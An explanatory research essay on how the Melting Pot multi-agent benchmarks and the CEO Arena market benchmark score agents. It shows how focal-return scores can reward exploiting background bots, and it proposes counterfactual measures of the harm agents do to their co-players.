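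The exclusion also affects other focal players. In the resident scenarios of Commons Harvest: Closed, three of the five focal players start outside the rooms. If the two players inside earn 100 each and the three outside earn nothing, the focal return is 40, the same as if all five had earned 40. Agapiou and colleagues point out that players could take turns inside, but that the score would not really reward turn-taking because it is "insensitive to the distribution of rewards over players". The researchers had never seen agents learn to take turns without help.

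The 2021 results show how much agents gained by excluding others. When four focal agents visited twelve bots in Commons Harvest: Closed, selfish V-MPO earned 81.2 and the other two selfish agents earned 44.0 and 34.4, while the prosocial agents earned between 1.5 and 4.7. These bots, too, would usually harvest sustainably once they controlled a room. But the selfish agents also did better when they played only with their training partners, earning 50.6 to 99.4 while the prosocial agents earned 16.8 to 27.6. Those averages counted all players equally, so the selfish groups harvested more apples in total. Defending a room gave its occupant a reason to let the apples grow back, and the prosocial groups did not find an equally good way to protect them.

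Focal players may also use force to uphold a convention. In one Allelopathic Harvest scenario, fourteen focal players share the field with two bots that may plant the wrong colour of berry, and Agapiou and colleagues advise the focal players to sanction them. A bot zapped twice within 50 steps loses 10 points and is removed for 25 steps. But berries ripen three times as fast when the whole field is one colour as when the three colours are evenly mixed, so a bot that stops planting the wrong colour after one warning zap could end up better off than if nobody had zapped it.

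### Harm that spreads among the bots

In the examples so far, the only players harmed were those that a focal player had defected on, zapped or kept out. The grim reciprocators can spread the harm to other players, because once provoked they also defect on one another. Leibo and colleagues describe "a wave of recrimination" that soon leads all the bots to defect.

In Chicken, this wave hurts the bots far more than the player who started it. Take one focal player and seven hair-trigger bots, and suppose again that everyone meets everyone else once. While all of them play dove, each earns 21. After a single hawk move by the focal player, worth 2 points to it, the bots gradually all become hawks. They now earn nothing from one another. If the focal player returns to dove, each bot gets 5 from meeting it, and the focal player gets 2 from each bot. The returns per full set of meetings are then:

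| | All play dove | After the wave |
|---|---|---|
| Focal player | 21 | 14 |
| Each bot | 21 | 5 |

The focal player loses 7, while the seven bots lose a total of 112. The loss of 7 should still deter a far-sighted agent if the episode is long. In the shorter 2021 episodes, the selfish agents outscored the prosocial ones against grim reciprocators in Chicken, and the exploiter scored highest, at 36.4.

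A focal player can also profit from fights that it did not start. In the 2021 version of Territory: Rooms, one scenario puts a single visitor among eight aggressive bots that are likely to attack one another. Leibo and colleagues write that the best strategy is often to wait for a battle and then move into the areas whose owners have gone. The exploiter earned 273.4 in this scenario, and no other agent earned more than 27.3. Selfish A3C averaged 236.3 in training, where nine players started with a room each, so the exploiter probably held more than one room's worth of walls.

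Moving into an empty room does little harm to a bot that has already left the game, although a surviving neighbour might have wanted the space. Provoking the battle that emptied the room would do more harm, but the land adds the same amount to the visitor's score whether the visitor provoked its neighbours to destroy each other or waited for them to do it.

### Harm that costs the focal player little

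Some harmful behaviour lowers the focal return so little that an agent may keep doing it and still score well. In Boat Race, six players pair up to row across a river and eat the apples on the other side. If the partners paddle together, the boat moves one place every three steps. A player can also flail, which gives the boat a 10% chance of moving at each step whatever the partner does. A player who paddles while its partner flails receives a penalty of 0.5.

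Two paddlers would cross a river ten places wide in 30 steps. If the focal player flails all the way, the crossing takes about 100 steps, and a partner who keeps paddling could lose up to 50 points in penalties. Both players lose some 70 steps of eating time, but only the partner is penalized. Agapiou and colleagues say that a flailing visitor will earn less on average "while causing large negative rewards to their partner". Yet they call flailing a reasonable strategy, if a bit less optimal, in a scenario with five focal players and one paddling bot. The score in that scenario is also averaged over the five focal players, so the delay to the one who shares the bot's boat counts for only a fifth.

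In Externality Mushrooms, a player can do damage with an even smaller loss of reward. Eating an orange mushroom reduces the eater's reward by 0.1 and destroys each red mushroom on the map with a probability of one in four. A red mushroom gives whoever eats it a reward of 1. If there are twenty red mushrooms on the map, eating one orange mushroom destroys five of them on average.

The focal player's total loss depends on who would have eaten those five red mushrooms. If four bots and one focal player had shared them equally, the bots would lose 4 in total and the focal player 1.1, including the 0.1 it lost directly. If the bots preferred red mushrooms and the focal player seldom ate any, its loss would be close to 0.1. Some of the damage is temporary, since red mushrooms can grow back and would spoil after 75 steps anyway. Eating orange mushrooms is not recommended in any of the scenario descriptions,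 and an agent that maximised its score would leave them alone. But agents do not learn perfectly, and one that had picked up the habit could lose so little that the loss would be indistinguishable from normal variation between training runs.

### Taking that need not harm anyone

High scores can also come from behaviour that looks selfish but does the bots little or no harm. In one Clean Up scenario, three focal players join four altruistic bots that spend their time cleaning the river and rarely eat. The focal players score best by staying in the orchard. Since the bots leave most of the apples uneaten, the focal players take little that anyone else would have used. Agapiou and colleagues say that the focal players can maximise social welfare only by eating. The 2021 results fit this reading, since prosocial agents earned 290.7 to 380.3 in this scenario and selfish agents 91.5 to 330.6,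 so agents could do well without disregarding others.

Factory of the Commons offers a similar opportunity. Players turn blue cubes into apples with two kinds of machine. The sustainable kind makes one apple and returns a cube, while the wasteful kind uses up the cube to make two apples. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that when the bots use only the sustainable machine, a visitor could run all but one of the remaining cubes through the wasteful machine, then keep reusing the last one in the sustainable machine. The bots recycle their own cubes, so they lose no apples to the visitor as long as they never need the spare cubes.

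Gift Refinements is less clear-cut. Players collect tokens worth 1 each. If a player gives a fresh token away, the recipient gets three, and each of those can triple once more when it changes hands. Some bots keep giving whether or not they get anything back, and the advice for the focal player is to accept their gifts and give nothing in return. Suppose a bot gives away one token. If the focal player keeps all three, it earns 3 and the bot earns nothing. If it passes one back, it keeps 2 and the bot gets 3. Keeping all three therefore earns the focal player 1 more and the bot 3 less than passing one back, the same differences as defecting makes in the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma.

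Whether this is harm depends on the reference policy. The visitor that keeps all three tokens leaves the bot worse off than a visitor that returns one would. But it may leave the bot no worse off than a visitor that collects its own tokens elsewhere, because the bot would then probably have given its token to somebody else.

The same question arises with the other mushrooms in Externality Mushrooms. A red one gives the eater 1, while a green one gives 0.4 to each of the five players. A visitor that eats a red mushroom instead of a green one earns 0.6 more, and the four bots miss out on a total of 1.6. Agapiou and colleagues write of exploiting bots that prefer green mushrooms. But the bots would miss out on the same 1.6 if the visitor ate nothing. The visitor has withheld a benefit from them, whereas a defector in Prisoner's Dilemma takes away the reward a cooperating bot would have received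 from a cooperative partner and leaves it with nothing.

The organisers of the Melting Pot contest labelled 51 test scenarios with the forms of cooperation each required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues used seven of these labels to estimate how likely each entry was to have the matching ability, and how well it did where the labels did not apply. The higher-scoring entries stood out most where no such ability was needed, while some lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity and convention following. The winner used a hand-written policy for each game, but several entries that relied on learning showed the same pattern.

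This is good evidence that an entry could score highly without being especially cooperative, but weaker evidence of exploitation. The estimates came from focal scores alone, some labels applied to only a few scenarios, and the model predicted some entries poorly. A visitor can succeed without reciprocating by eating apples while altruists clean, or by defecting on unconditional cooperators.

### What a perfect score means

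The exploiter often sets the top of the scale. Where it does, a score of 1 means matching a selfish agent that trained against the same bots it is tested on, and a considerate agent may be unable to reach it. In Prisoner's Dilemma, the exploiter earned 55.7 among the seven cooperators, which is about 14 encounters at 4 each. An agent that completed as many encounters but always cooperated would earn about 42, for a score of 0.74. In Chicken, by the same calculation, an agent that always played dove would earn about 59 to the exploiter's 98.9, for a score of 0.58. Both agents would score lower only because they didn't gain at the bots' expense.

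The exploiter only roughly approximates the best possible selfish policy, because it too has to learn. In version 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues list eleven scenarios in which it did no better than random play, not counting five in which they replaced it with a stronger one. Selfish agents that had never trained with the bots sometimes beat it. In the 2021 Territory: Open scenario with eight active bots, for example, selfish V-MPO earned 94.2 and the exploiter 60.5. In other scenarios, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma with two cooperating bots, a more cooperative agent set the top score, so a score of 1 did not reflect selfish play.

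Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters could provide a better upper bound in games that require cooperation if they shared their rewards within the group. This would help when exploiters fail because nobody cleans the river, but the score would still leave out the bots' rewards. In the simplified Prisoner's Dilemma with six focal players and two bots, perfect reward-sharing exploiters would cooperate among themselves, defect on the bots and earn 23 each. A population that cooperated with everyone would earn 21 each and fall short of a perfect score, although the bots would earn seven times as much as they would against the exploiters.

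The contest kept the scale fixed at the range of the 2.0 baseline results, so entries could score above 1, and they averaged about 1.2. An entry could score above 1 by exploiting the bots more thoroughly than the exploiter had, or by cooperating better than any earlier agent.

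## What did Melting Pot's designers find when they measured background returns?

The bots' own returns would help show how a contest entry scored above 1. Melting Pot's designers, Leibo and colleagues, proposed measuring those returns from the start. They accept that anyone considering trained agents for practical use will need to know more than the focal return, and they think the agents' effect on the bots may indicate how they would affect people. A drop in background return could expose negative externalities, which they describe as side effects that reach the broader population "while sparing the focal population". They also propose measuring how equal the bots' returns are, to see whether the bots share any benefit or harm fairly.

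Agapiou and colleagues repeat both proposals and add a reason for keeping the focal return as the main score: many other reasonable metrics fail in some part of the suite. Their example is the total return of all players, which is always zero in a zero-sum game. Background return does not fail in the same way. With *m* focal players and *n* bots, a zero-sum game gives

$$R_{\text{background}} = -\frac{m}{n}\,R_{\text{focal}}$$

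so the background return is redundant there, but it still means something. In the mixed-motive games that make up most of the suite, it can change while the focal return stays the same.

### Better for the bots, worse for the score

In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Leibo and colleagues tested both metrics on the selfish and prosocial variants of A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. They left out the zero-sum games, and also resident mode, because they wanted a large enough sample of bots in each scenario. That left the visitor scenarios and those that divide the slots evenly.

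On average, the bots earned more beside the prosocial variant of each algorithm than beside the selfish one. In the main ranking, however, prosocial agents had lower focal scores overall. That ranking covers more scenarios, but the contrast remains when the comparison is limited to the kinds of scenario used for the background returns. There are 39 of these, which allows 117 comparisons between the selfish and prosocial variants of the same algorithm. In the published focal returns, the selfish variant earned more in 104 comparisons, the prosocial variant earned more in 12 (half of them in Clean Up), and one was a tie. A developer choosing between the variants by focal return would therefore usually have picked the selfish one, which on average would have left the bots worse off.

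Leibo and colleagues find the bots' gain unsurprising, because the prosocial agents had trained to maximise other players' rewards. But the other players in training were their training partners, and the bots were strangers. The agents may have carried helpful habits over to the bots, and they may also have harmed the bots less because they did less of everything. In Commons Harvest: Closed, the prosocial visitors took very few of the apples that the twelve bots could have eaten. Among the seven cooperators in Prisoner's Dilemma, prosocial A3C completed far fewer encounters than selfish A3C, so it had fewer chances to hurt anyone. Distinguishing help from inactivity would require comparing the agents with a reference policy, but the appendix compares them only with one another.

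The designers' rescaling also hides the size of the effect. They converted the background returns in each scenario to a scale from 0 to 1, as they had the focal returns. In the invented orchard, the bots averaged 15 apples beside one policy and 2 beside the other. If those were the only policies compared, they would score 1 and 0, just as they would if the averages were 15 and 14.9. Readers can use the rescaled figures to rank agents by how well the bots did beside them, but not to tell how much the bots lost. The paper's table of raw returns lists only focal returns.

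The results also come from a single training run for each agent in each game. Another run of the same algorithm might have produced a population that treated the bots differently, especially in games where agents settle on arbitrary conventions.

Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking were exceptions to the average result. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to "lazy agents", which are rewarded for their partners' work when players share all rewards, and so may never learn to do their own. This explanation fits Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles well. In training there, the prosocial agents earned 5.1 to 73.7 and the selfish agents earned 82.3 to 237.9, so the prosocial agents had less skill with which to help the bots.

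This explanation fits the cooking games less well. In both games, all six types of agent earned 0.0 in training and in universalization mode, so the selfish agents had not learned to cook either. If the bots did better beside selfish agents, there must be another reason, perhaps that these agents got in the way less.

### What the exclusions removed

Leibo and colleagues left out the zero-sum games because, they said, the focal population's effect on the bots is negative by definition. The effect is negative only if the focal players win. In King of the Hill, where two teams of four fight over the centre of the map, selfish A3C averaged −969.5 against one team of bots, so each bot gained on average as much as each focal player lost.

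Some scenarios in these games also put bots on both sides. In one Capture the Flag scenario, a single focal agent joins three bots against four others. When the exploiter played this role, it earned 5.7. Teammates share the payoff, so its three partners also earned 5.7 each, while the four opponents lost 5.7 each. The average over all seven bots is about −0.8, which is far from the result for either group. Background return would need to be split by team to be useful here.

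Leaving out resident mode limited the analysis more. Outside the zero-sum games, the 2021 release has 62 scenarios with bots, of which 23 are resident scenarios. Commons Harvest: Open has only resident scenarios, so it dropped out of the analysis entirely. Clean Up lost four of its seven scenarios, including all those with free riders or with bots that clean only when others do. The remaining three have bots that nearly always clean, or that take turns cleaning and eating.

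Several of the missing scenarios are ones where the designers recommend zapping the bots:

| Resident scenarios (2021) | Focal players | Bots | Advice from Leibo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest | 15 | 1 | Zap the bot so that it cannot plant too many green berries |
| Commons Harvest: Open (two scenarios) | 14 or 10 | 2 or 6 | Zap the bots whenever they come too close to a patch |
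| Commons Harvest: Closed (two scenarios) | 14 or 10 | 2 or 6 | Capture a room and zap anyone who comes out of the corridor |
| Territory: Open | 8 | 1 | Often, zap the bot early |

The appendix therefore doesn't report whether this advice would lower the bots' returns, or by how much. In Territory: Open, a zapped bot is out for the rest of the episode and almost certainly ends up worse off. In Commons Harvest: Open, the bots strip patches bare if nobody stops them, so driving them off could leave more apples for everyone, including them. A measurement would have been most useful in these cases, because we can't tell from the rules alone whether the bots end up worse off.

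The analysis did keep a visitor scenario of Commons Harvest: Closed in which the advice is much the same. But that scenario has four focal players and twelve bots, and a minority usually affects each bot less than a majority does. The difference can be large in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If every pair of players again meets once under the 2021 payoffs, a lone visitor that defects on seven cooperators reduces each bot's return from 21 to 18, while six residents that defect on two cooperators reduce it to 3.

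The concern about sample size was reasonable, but running more episodes would have solved it, because seven episodes with one bot yield as many bot returns as one episode with seven bots.

### How equal were the bots' returns?

The equality metric comes from earlier work by Perolat and colleagues on how agents share a common resource. It is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. For *n* bots with returns $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the formula is

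$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|r_i^+ - r_j^+\right|}{2n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^+}$$

where $r_i^+$ is the bot's return if that is positive and zero otherwise. The top of the fraction adds up the gaps between all pairs of bots, and the bottom scales the result by what they earned in total. If all the bots have the same positive return, there are no gaps and *Q* is 1.

Leibo and colleagues found that prosocial agents usually did not lower equality among the bots, and concluded that the bots' higher average return had no downside. The notable exception was Chicken, where the prosocial agents greatly raised the bots' average return but made their returns slightly less equal. The designers think the prosocial agents gave the bots more cooperators to exploit, but not enough for every bot to find one.

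The rules of the game make this plausible. A visitor left the game for a time whenever a hawk caught it playing dove, so the bots had only about four chances to catch it per episode. Suppose seven bots would each have earned 10 without the visitor, but four of them catch it once each and gain 5. The average return of the seven rises from 10 to about 12.9, while *Q* falls from 1 to 0.90. No bot has lost anything, so a fall in equality does not by itself show harm.

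When only one bot has a positive return, *Q* is 1/*n*, not 0 as the paper states. If three bots earn 10, 0 and 0, the gaps add up to 40 and the denominator is 60, so *Q* is 1 − 40/60, or one third. The lowest possible value is therefore 0.33 with three bots, 0.14 with seven and 0.08 with twelve, which matters when comparing scenarios of different sizes. Researchers can correct this by using (*nQ* − 1)/(*n* − 1), which runs from 0 to 1 when there are at least two bots.

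With only one bot, *Q* is 1 whenever the bot earns anything, so the designers had good reason to leave single-bot resident scenarios out of this metric, however many episodes they could have run. If no bot has a positive return, the formula divides zero by zero, so a focal population that prevented every bot from earning anything would have no equality score.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats every negative return as zero. Returns of 10, 10 and −100 therefore give the same *Q* as returns of 10, 10 and 0, which is 0.67. This can happen in games with penalties, such as Allelopathic Harvest and version 2.0's Boat Race. Leaving the negative returns in would not work either, because returns of 10, 10 and −19 total only 1 and would give a *Q* of about −18. The average return reflects the loss, falling from 6.7 when the third bot earns 0 to −26.7 when it earns −100. Anyone using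 the equality metric therefore needs to look at the average too.

Even when no returns are negative, *Q* does not measure whether the bots share a benefit or harm fairly, as the designers wanted, because it measures how equal their final returns are rather than how equal the changes in those returns are. In the invented orchard, each of the three bots lost 13 apples to zapping, so they shared the harm equally. But their returns fell from 17, 15 and 13 to 4, 2 and 0, and *Q* fell from 0.94 to 0.56, because the same gaps are larger relative to a smaller total.

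*Q* can also err in the other direction, rising when one bot bears all the harm. If three bots would have earned 20, 10 and 10, and the focal players take 10 from the first, *Q* rises from 0.83 to 1.

Even when both metrics improve, an individual bot can be worse off. Suppose the focal players change the bots' returns from 20, 10 and 10 to 15 each. The average rises from 13.3 to 15 and *Q* rises to 1, but the first bot loses 5. The 2021 finding of higher average returns with little or no loss of equality therefore suggests that the bots benefited as a group from playing beside prosocial agents, but some individual bots may still have done worse.

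### What the 2.0 report and the code record

Agapiou and colleagues did not repeat the demonstration for version 2.0. Their main results and learning curves cover only focal returns. Prosocial agents again scored lower than selfish ones overall, but this time there are no background returns to compare with that ranking. Background returns for version 2.0 would have been more reliable than the earlier ones, because the designers now trained each agent three times per game. They would also have covered games missing from the first release, such as Coins and Externality Mushrooms, where players can directly reduce what others earn. In their discussion, the designers ask whether agents will learn policies with "an equitable distribution of returns", and call such questions important for AI safety and fairness.

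Calculating background returns should take little extra work, because every player earns rewards during a test. Since version 1.0.3, each scenario's settings have also identified the focal players, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, a list of changes to the software. The developers later added a notebook for viewing results, evaluation tools, and the results of the 2023 contest. Agapiou and colleagues hoped that standard evaluation scripts would help other researchers reanalyse published results and find blind spots. However, neither the list of changes nor Google DeepMind's code page specifies whether the saved results include background returns.

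If they do not, there may be another way to recover the average. Version 2.1.1 added "collective return" to the observations that the software permits. Agapiou and colleagues use the term for the sum of all players' rewards. Anyone who has saved that total, *T*, along with the focal return can work out the background return by subtraction:

$$R_{\text{background}} = \frac{T - m\,R_{\text{focal}}}{n}$$

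In the orchard with zapping, the five players ate 46 apples and the two focal players averaged 20, so the three bots averaged (46 − 40)/3 = 2. These figures are not enough to calculate the equality metric, which requires each bot's individual return.

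## How can harm to co-players be measured?

Harm to background players is how far the focal players reduce their return, so measuring it requires knowing what they would have earned otherwise. In the invented orchard, the zapped bots were harmed because they averaged 2 apples each, when they would have averaged 15 if the focal players had left them alone. The same average would not indicate harm to river-cleaning bots that average 2 whoever they play with. Leibo and colleagues propose checking whether the bots are "negatively impacted by the introduction of the focal population", which suggests a comparison with a game that the focal population never joined, but they do not specify who would fill its slots in that game.

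An evaluator can fill them with a reference policy and run the scenario twice, once with the focal players and once with the reference policy in the same slots, keeping the bots and everything else the same. The externality on bot *j* is then

$$e_j = \mathbb{E}[R_j \mid \text{focal policy}] - \mathbb{E}[R_j \mid \text{reference policy}]$$

and a negative value means that the focal players harmed that bot. The second term matters as much as the first, and there are several candidates for it.

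### Choosing a reference policy

The simplest comparison is with an empty slot. It captures every effect of the newcomer's presence, which may be too much in an orchard, because every apple the newcomer eats that a bot would have reached counts as a loss to the bot. Emptying a slot can also disrupt the game. Boat Race has six players who row in pairs, so removing one always leaves another without a partner. Melting Pot 2.0 can build a substrate for different numbers of players, but only between a minimum and a maximum.

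An inactive player keeps the number of players the same, and version 2.0 already has bots that do nothing. These bots still affect the game. In the small kitchen in Collaborative Cooking: Cramped, the idle bot blocks one of the places where players pick up supplies. In the matrix games of version 2.0, every player starts with one of each resource, so an idle player that gets zapped plays an even mixture of the available strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a bot that has committed almost fully to cooperating would earn about 1.5 from an idle player, half of what it would earn from a cooperator.

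Random play is a convenient baseline because the designers already run it to set the bottom of the scale, but it can harm co-players. In Allelopathic Harvest, one of the ten actions fires the zapping beam and three plant berries, so a random player plants every colour and sometimes hits other players. In the Territory games, two stray hits would remove a bot permanently. A mildly harmful policy can seem harmless when compared with random play that does this much damage. In the cooking scenarios where random play scored highest, however, it would be a hard standard to meet.

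Another option is to fill the slot with a bot from the same background population. This suits visitor scenarios because it shows how the locals would have fared among themselves. But the standard then depends on how the locals behave, so a visitor that attacks its neighbours as often as an aggressive Territory bot does would have an externality of about zero.

Comparison with a cooperator is the strictest standard, because every failure to help then counts as harm. A cooperator is also hard to define in some games. In Allelopathic Harvest, players who prefer red berries and those who prefer green would disagree about which colour a cooperator should plant.

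Finally, an evaluator can write a fixed rule for each substrate, such as never zapping and eating apples only where at least three others grow nearby. Anyone can inspect and rerun such a rule. But Melting Pot has over 50 substrates, and someone would have to decide what counts as ordinary decent behaviour in each one.

### One encounter in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Whether a visitor harmed a bot can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Under the 2021 payoffs, a cooperating bot earns 3 from a cooperator and nothing from a defector. A defecting visitor therefore leaves the bot 3 worse off than a cooperating visitor would. But the bot would also have earned nothing if the visitor's slot had been empty, so against that baseline the defector did no harm in that encounter.

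The 2021 rules then remove the bot from the game for 200 steps, because it earned less than the defector. The bot loses whatever it would have earned from the other players in that time. A cooperating visitor can also remove the bot by zapping it first, because when both players earn the same, the one who was zapped leaves.

Suppose that seven cooperating bots have time for every possible encounter in a round of 200 steps. Each encounter between two of them pays 6 in total and removes one of them, so without a visitor they have six encounters and earn 36. Now let a visitor have a single encounter with one bot at the start of the round:

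| Visitor | Bot's reward from the encounter | Bot's reward in the whole round | All seven bots' reward in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | 5.1 on average | 36 |
| Defects | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Cooperates and fires first | 3 | 3 | 33 |
| Cooperates, but the bot fires first | 3 | 8.1 on average | 39 |

The defector lowers the bots' total score by 6 compared with an empty slot, and the bot it meets bears about 5.1 of that loss. Even the cooperator that fires first lowers the total by 3 compared with an empty slot. The defector lowers it by 3 compared with that cooperator, and by 9 compared with a cooperator that lets the bot fire first.

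Real agents complete fewer encounters than this, so bots would spend less time out of play. Selfish A3C still had about eight encounters per episode with seven cooperators, which could have kept bots out of play for up to 1,600 of their combined 7,000 steps. In version 2.0, both players leave after every encounter, for the same length of time whatever they played. The lost time therefore cancels out when the reference is a cooperator, but not when it is an empty slot.

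### What should count as the default?

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an act harms people if they would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this into a formula that compares what happened with what would have happened under a stated default action or policy. The paper argues that no single default suits every case.

In one of their examples, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs he would have liked. If giving is the default, she has harmed him, although most people would say that she only failed to benefit him. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, giving the clubs is the obvious default and withholding them is harm, even though Bob ends up without clubs in both cases. An evaluator who uses a cooperator as the reference policy in effect treats the bots as customers who have paid. That seems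 fair for a bot that has just cooperated with the visitor, but less so for one that has only given an unrequested token to a stranger in Gift Refinements.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An act harms someone if it causes their outcome to fall below that level. They expect people to disagree about the level and see this as an advantage, because it shows what a dispute is about. In their example, a diagnostic system misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the outcome with what a human doctor would probably have achieved, while the hospital compares it with what was possible under a policy of using the system, which is more accurate overall. (They first settle whether there was harm at all, and leave the amount to a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022).)

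The two approaches can give different results for the same bot. Suppose the default level is 15 apples, and a focal player reduces a bot's harvest from 30 to 20. The harm is zero under the second approach because the bot is still above the default level, but it is 10 under the first if the default action would have left the bot with 30. Richens and colleagues make a similar objection using a lottery winner who loses half the money to a thief and is still rich. Beckers and colleagues could answer by raising the default to the full winnings. A fixed level would be simpler for a benchmark because it requires only one number per bot, but a focal population could then take everything above that level without penalty.

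Other players' responses also complicate the measurement. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the total harm is zero. Richens and colleagues also define direct harm, which holds Eve's behaviour fixed at what she actually did. Eve did not rob Bob, so he would have kept his clubs without Alice's theft, and by this measure Alice harmed him.

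In Territory, a visitor might zap a bot that an aggressive neighbour was about to zap. Rerunning the episode with a peaceful reference policy in the visitor's place would give a total externality near zero, because the neighbour would remove the bot instead. To find the direct effect, an evaluator would have to replay the neighbour's recorded actions. A simulator can do that, but after a few dozen steps the actions would no longer fit the situation. For example, the neighbour would be firing at players who had moved elsewhere. The total effect is therefore more practical to measure in long games.

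*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), a paper on side effects, adds a term to an agent's training reward for the future return that others in the environment can expect. Depending on the term's weight, the agent can be anything from selfish to selfless. If the term rewards gains as well as penalising losses, the agent can make up for hurting one player by helping another. Penalising only losses requires a baseline, such as the return the others could expect at the start of the episode. In Clean Up, using that baseline would penalise the agent for pollution that builds up whoever is playing. Comparing the agent's run with a reference policy's run avoids this, because the river gets dirty in both.

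### Matched replacement in CEO Arena

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, September 2026) includes this kind of comparison in its main results. In this benchmark, eight companies, each run by a language model, compete in a simulated market for 500 days. Every seven days, each model can change its company's prices, stock orders, advertising, research and customer service. It can see its own company's accounts and public prices, but cannot see its rivals' accounts or send them messages. Simulated customers choose among all the available offers or buy nothing, so a better offer from one company makes a sale less likely for each of the others.

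All the companies start with $500,000 in cash and the same small stock. A company's score is its final cash plus the liquidation value of its stock, minus what it was worth at the start.

The reference policy, Rule, is a fixed operating policy that runs a company without a language model. Yan and colleagues selected it in a separate search. To measure a model's effect, they run the market once with the model and once with Rule in the same seat. Both runs use the same economic seed, a number that fixes the market's random events. The other seven models keep their seats and are free to respond.

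Let $S_i$ be company *i*'s score when model *B* is playing, and $S'_i$ its score when Rule has *B*'s seat. The private gain of *B* and its externality on a rival *A* are

$$\text{private gain} = S_B - S'_{\text{Rule}} \qquad\qquad e_A = S_A - S'_A$$

and the two kinds of effect add up to the change in the whole market:

$$\text{market change} = \text{private gain} + \sum_{A \neq B} e_A$$

One line-up has all eight models, and each of the eight others has Rule in place of one model. Running each line-up with three seeds makes 27 main runs. The table gives the averages over the seeds, in thousands of dollars.

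| Model | Private gain | Average effect per rival | Total effect on seven rivals | Market change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 131.55 | −31.60 | −221.22 | −89.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 116.36 | 50.05 | 350.33 | 466.68 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23.28 | 19.09 | 133.64 | 156.92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.62 | −13.97 | −97.82 | −84.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −53.09 | 15.55 | 108.87 | 55.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −54.96 | −74.04 | −518.29 | −573.25 |
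| Claude Sonnet 5 | −327.00 | −18.72 | −131.05 | −458.05 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −460.22 | −25.67 | −179.67 | −639.88 |

Sol and Astra had similar private gains and opposite effects on their rivals. Anyone comparing them by private gain alone would slightly prefer Sol, although its rivals lost more than it gained. The company accounts point to a possible reason. Compared with Rule, Sol won more additional consumer orders than Astra did at every seed. Its rivals lost more revenue than they saved by cutting their spending, while Astra's rivals saved more than they lost. (The rivals' "gains" beside Astra were mostly smaller losses, since the eight companies together lost money at all three seeds.)

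Three seeds are few for effects this variable. The published effects on Sol's individual rivals sum to −$332.57k, +$196.75k and −$527.83k at the three seeds, so its rivals were better off at one of them. Astra's rivals gained at all three seeds. But when Yan and colleagues ran the first seed twice more, the totals for Astra were −$167.57k and +$312.72k, compared with +$365.87k in the main run. The economic seed was the same each time, so differences in how the language models played were enough to reverse the sign. Sol's totals varied much less across the three runs at that seed, from −$319.71k to −$346.98k.

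Effects on particular rivals are even harder to measure. Among the 56 pairs of a model and a rival, Yan and colleagues found four whose average effect was larger than its standard deviation over five observations, three of them from the same seed. Astra raised the scores of both DeepSeek models, Sol lowered Sonnet's, and DeepSeek V4 Pro lowered Doubao's. Even these four effects include the responses of the other six companies, which were adapting too. If Sol cuts its prices and a third company follows, Sol's externality includes the damage from both cuts. That is appropriate for a total effect, but it doesn't show which company took which customers.

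Yan and colleagues also tested a second reference policy, No Action, which never changes the company's initial prices and budgets. It is closer to an inactive player than to an empty slot, since the company keeps trading. At the first seed, averaged over the three runs, Astra's rivals gained $170.34k compared with Rule but lost $152.47k compared with No Action. Doubao's rivals lost $199.13k compared with Rule but gained $102.15k compared with No Action. Sol's rivals lost similar amounts under both references, $333.09k compared with Rule and $353.99k compared with No Action.

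The total effect on rivals had the same sign under the Rule and No Action baselines for five of the eight models. The market change had the same sign for seven, which Yan and colleagues take as support for their aggregate results. This is weaker evidence about harm to rivals, because the market change includes the model's own gain or loss. In Astra's seat, No Action earned about $101k less than Rule, so it was probably a weaker competitor and left more business for everyone else. Each model also had only one No Action run, so chance may account for some of the sign changes.

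### Loss per player and total loss

Sol caused each rival to lose an average of $31.60k, about a quarter of its own gain of $131.55k. But the seven rivals together lost $221.22k, 1.7 times what Sol gained. Background return is also an average, so it understates the total harm when there are many bots and few focal players.

Suppose again that everyone meets once under the 2021 payoffs, ignoring removals, but with one visitor among seven cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma. By defecting, the visitor earns 28 instead of 21, a gain of 7. The background return, an average per bot, falls by 3, from 21 to 18. Comparing the gain of 7 with the fall of 3 understates the harm, because the seven bots lost 21 in total.

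When six focal players defect only on two bots, each focal player gains 2 and each bot loses 18, so the per-player figures give the opposite impression. The exchange is still exactly as wasteful as before, because each defection raises the focal player's score by 1 and lowers the bot's by 3. In total, the focal players gain 12 and the bots lose 36.

To put the figures on the same footing, an evaluator can convert a change in background return into the bots' total change per focal player:

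$$\frac{n}{m}\,\Delta R_{\text{background}}$$

For one visitor among seven bots, the multiplier is 7, so the fall of 3 becomes 21 per focal player. For six residents with two bots, the multiplier is one third, so the fall of 18 becomes 6. The unconverted figure still shows how much worse off a typical bot is.

Small losses per bot are also harder to detect. Suppose the seven bots' average return has a standard deviation of 10 across episodes. An evaluator would then need about 200 episodes with each policy to estimate a fall of 3 with a standard error of 1. That is feasible for small trained networks in a simulator, but much less feasible in CEO Arena, where the 53 runs used more than 8 billion tokens.

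### What background return cannot register

Even a good reference policy cannot reveal harm to a bot whose return would be the same whatever happened to it. For example, removing an idle Territory bot that would have earned nothing has zero externality under any reference policy. Melting Pot substrates emit an event whenever one player zaps another, and these events can depend on which players were involved, so an evaluator should be able to count how often focal players hit bots. This count would not measure harm, since a warning zap in Allelopathic Harvest may leave its target better off, but it would distinguish a visitor that shoots idle neighbours from one that leaves them alone.

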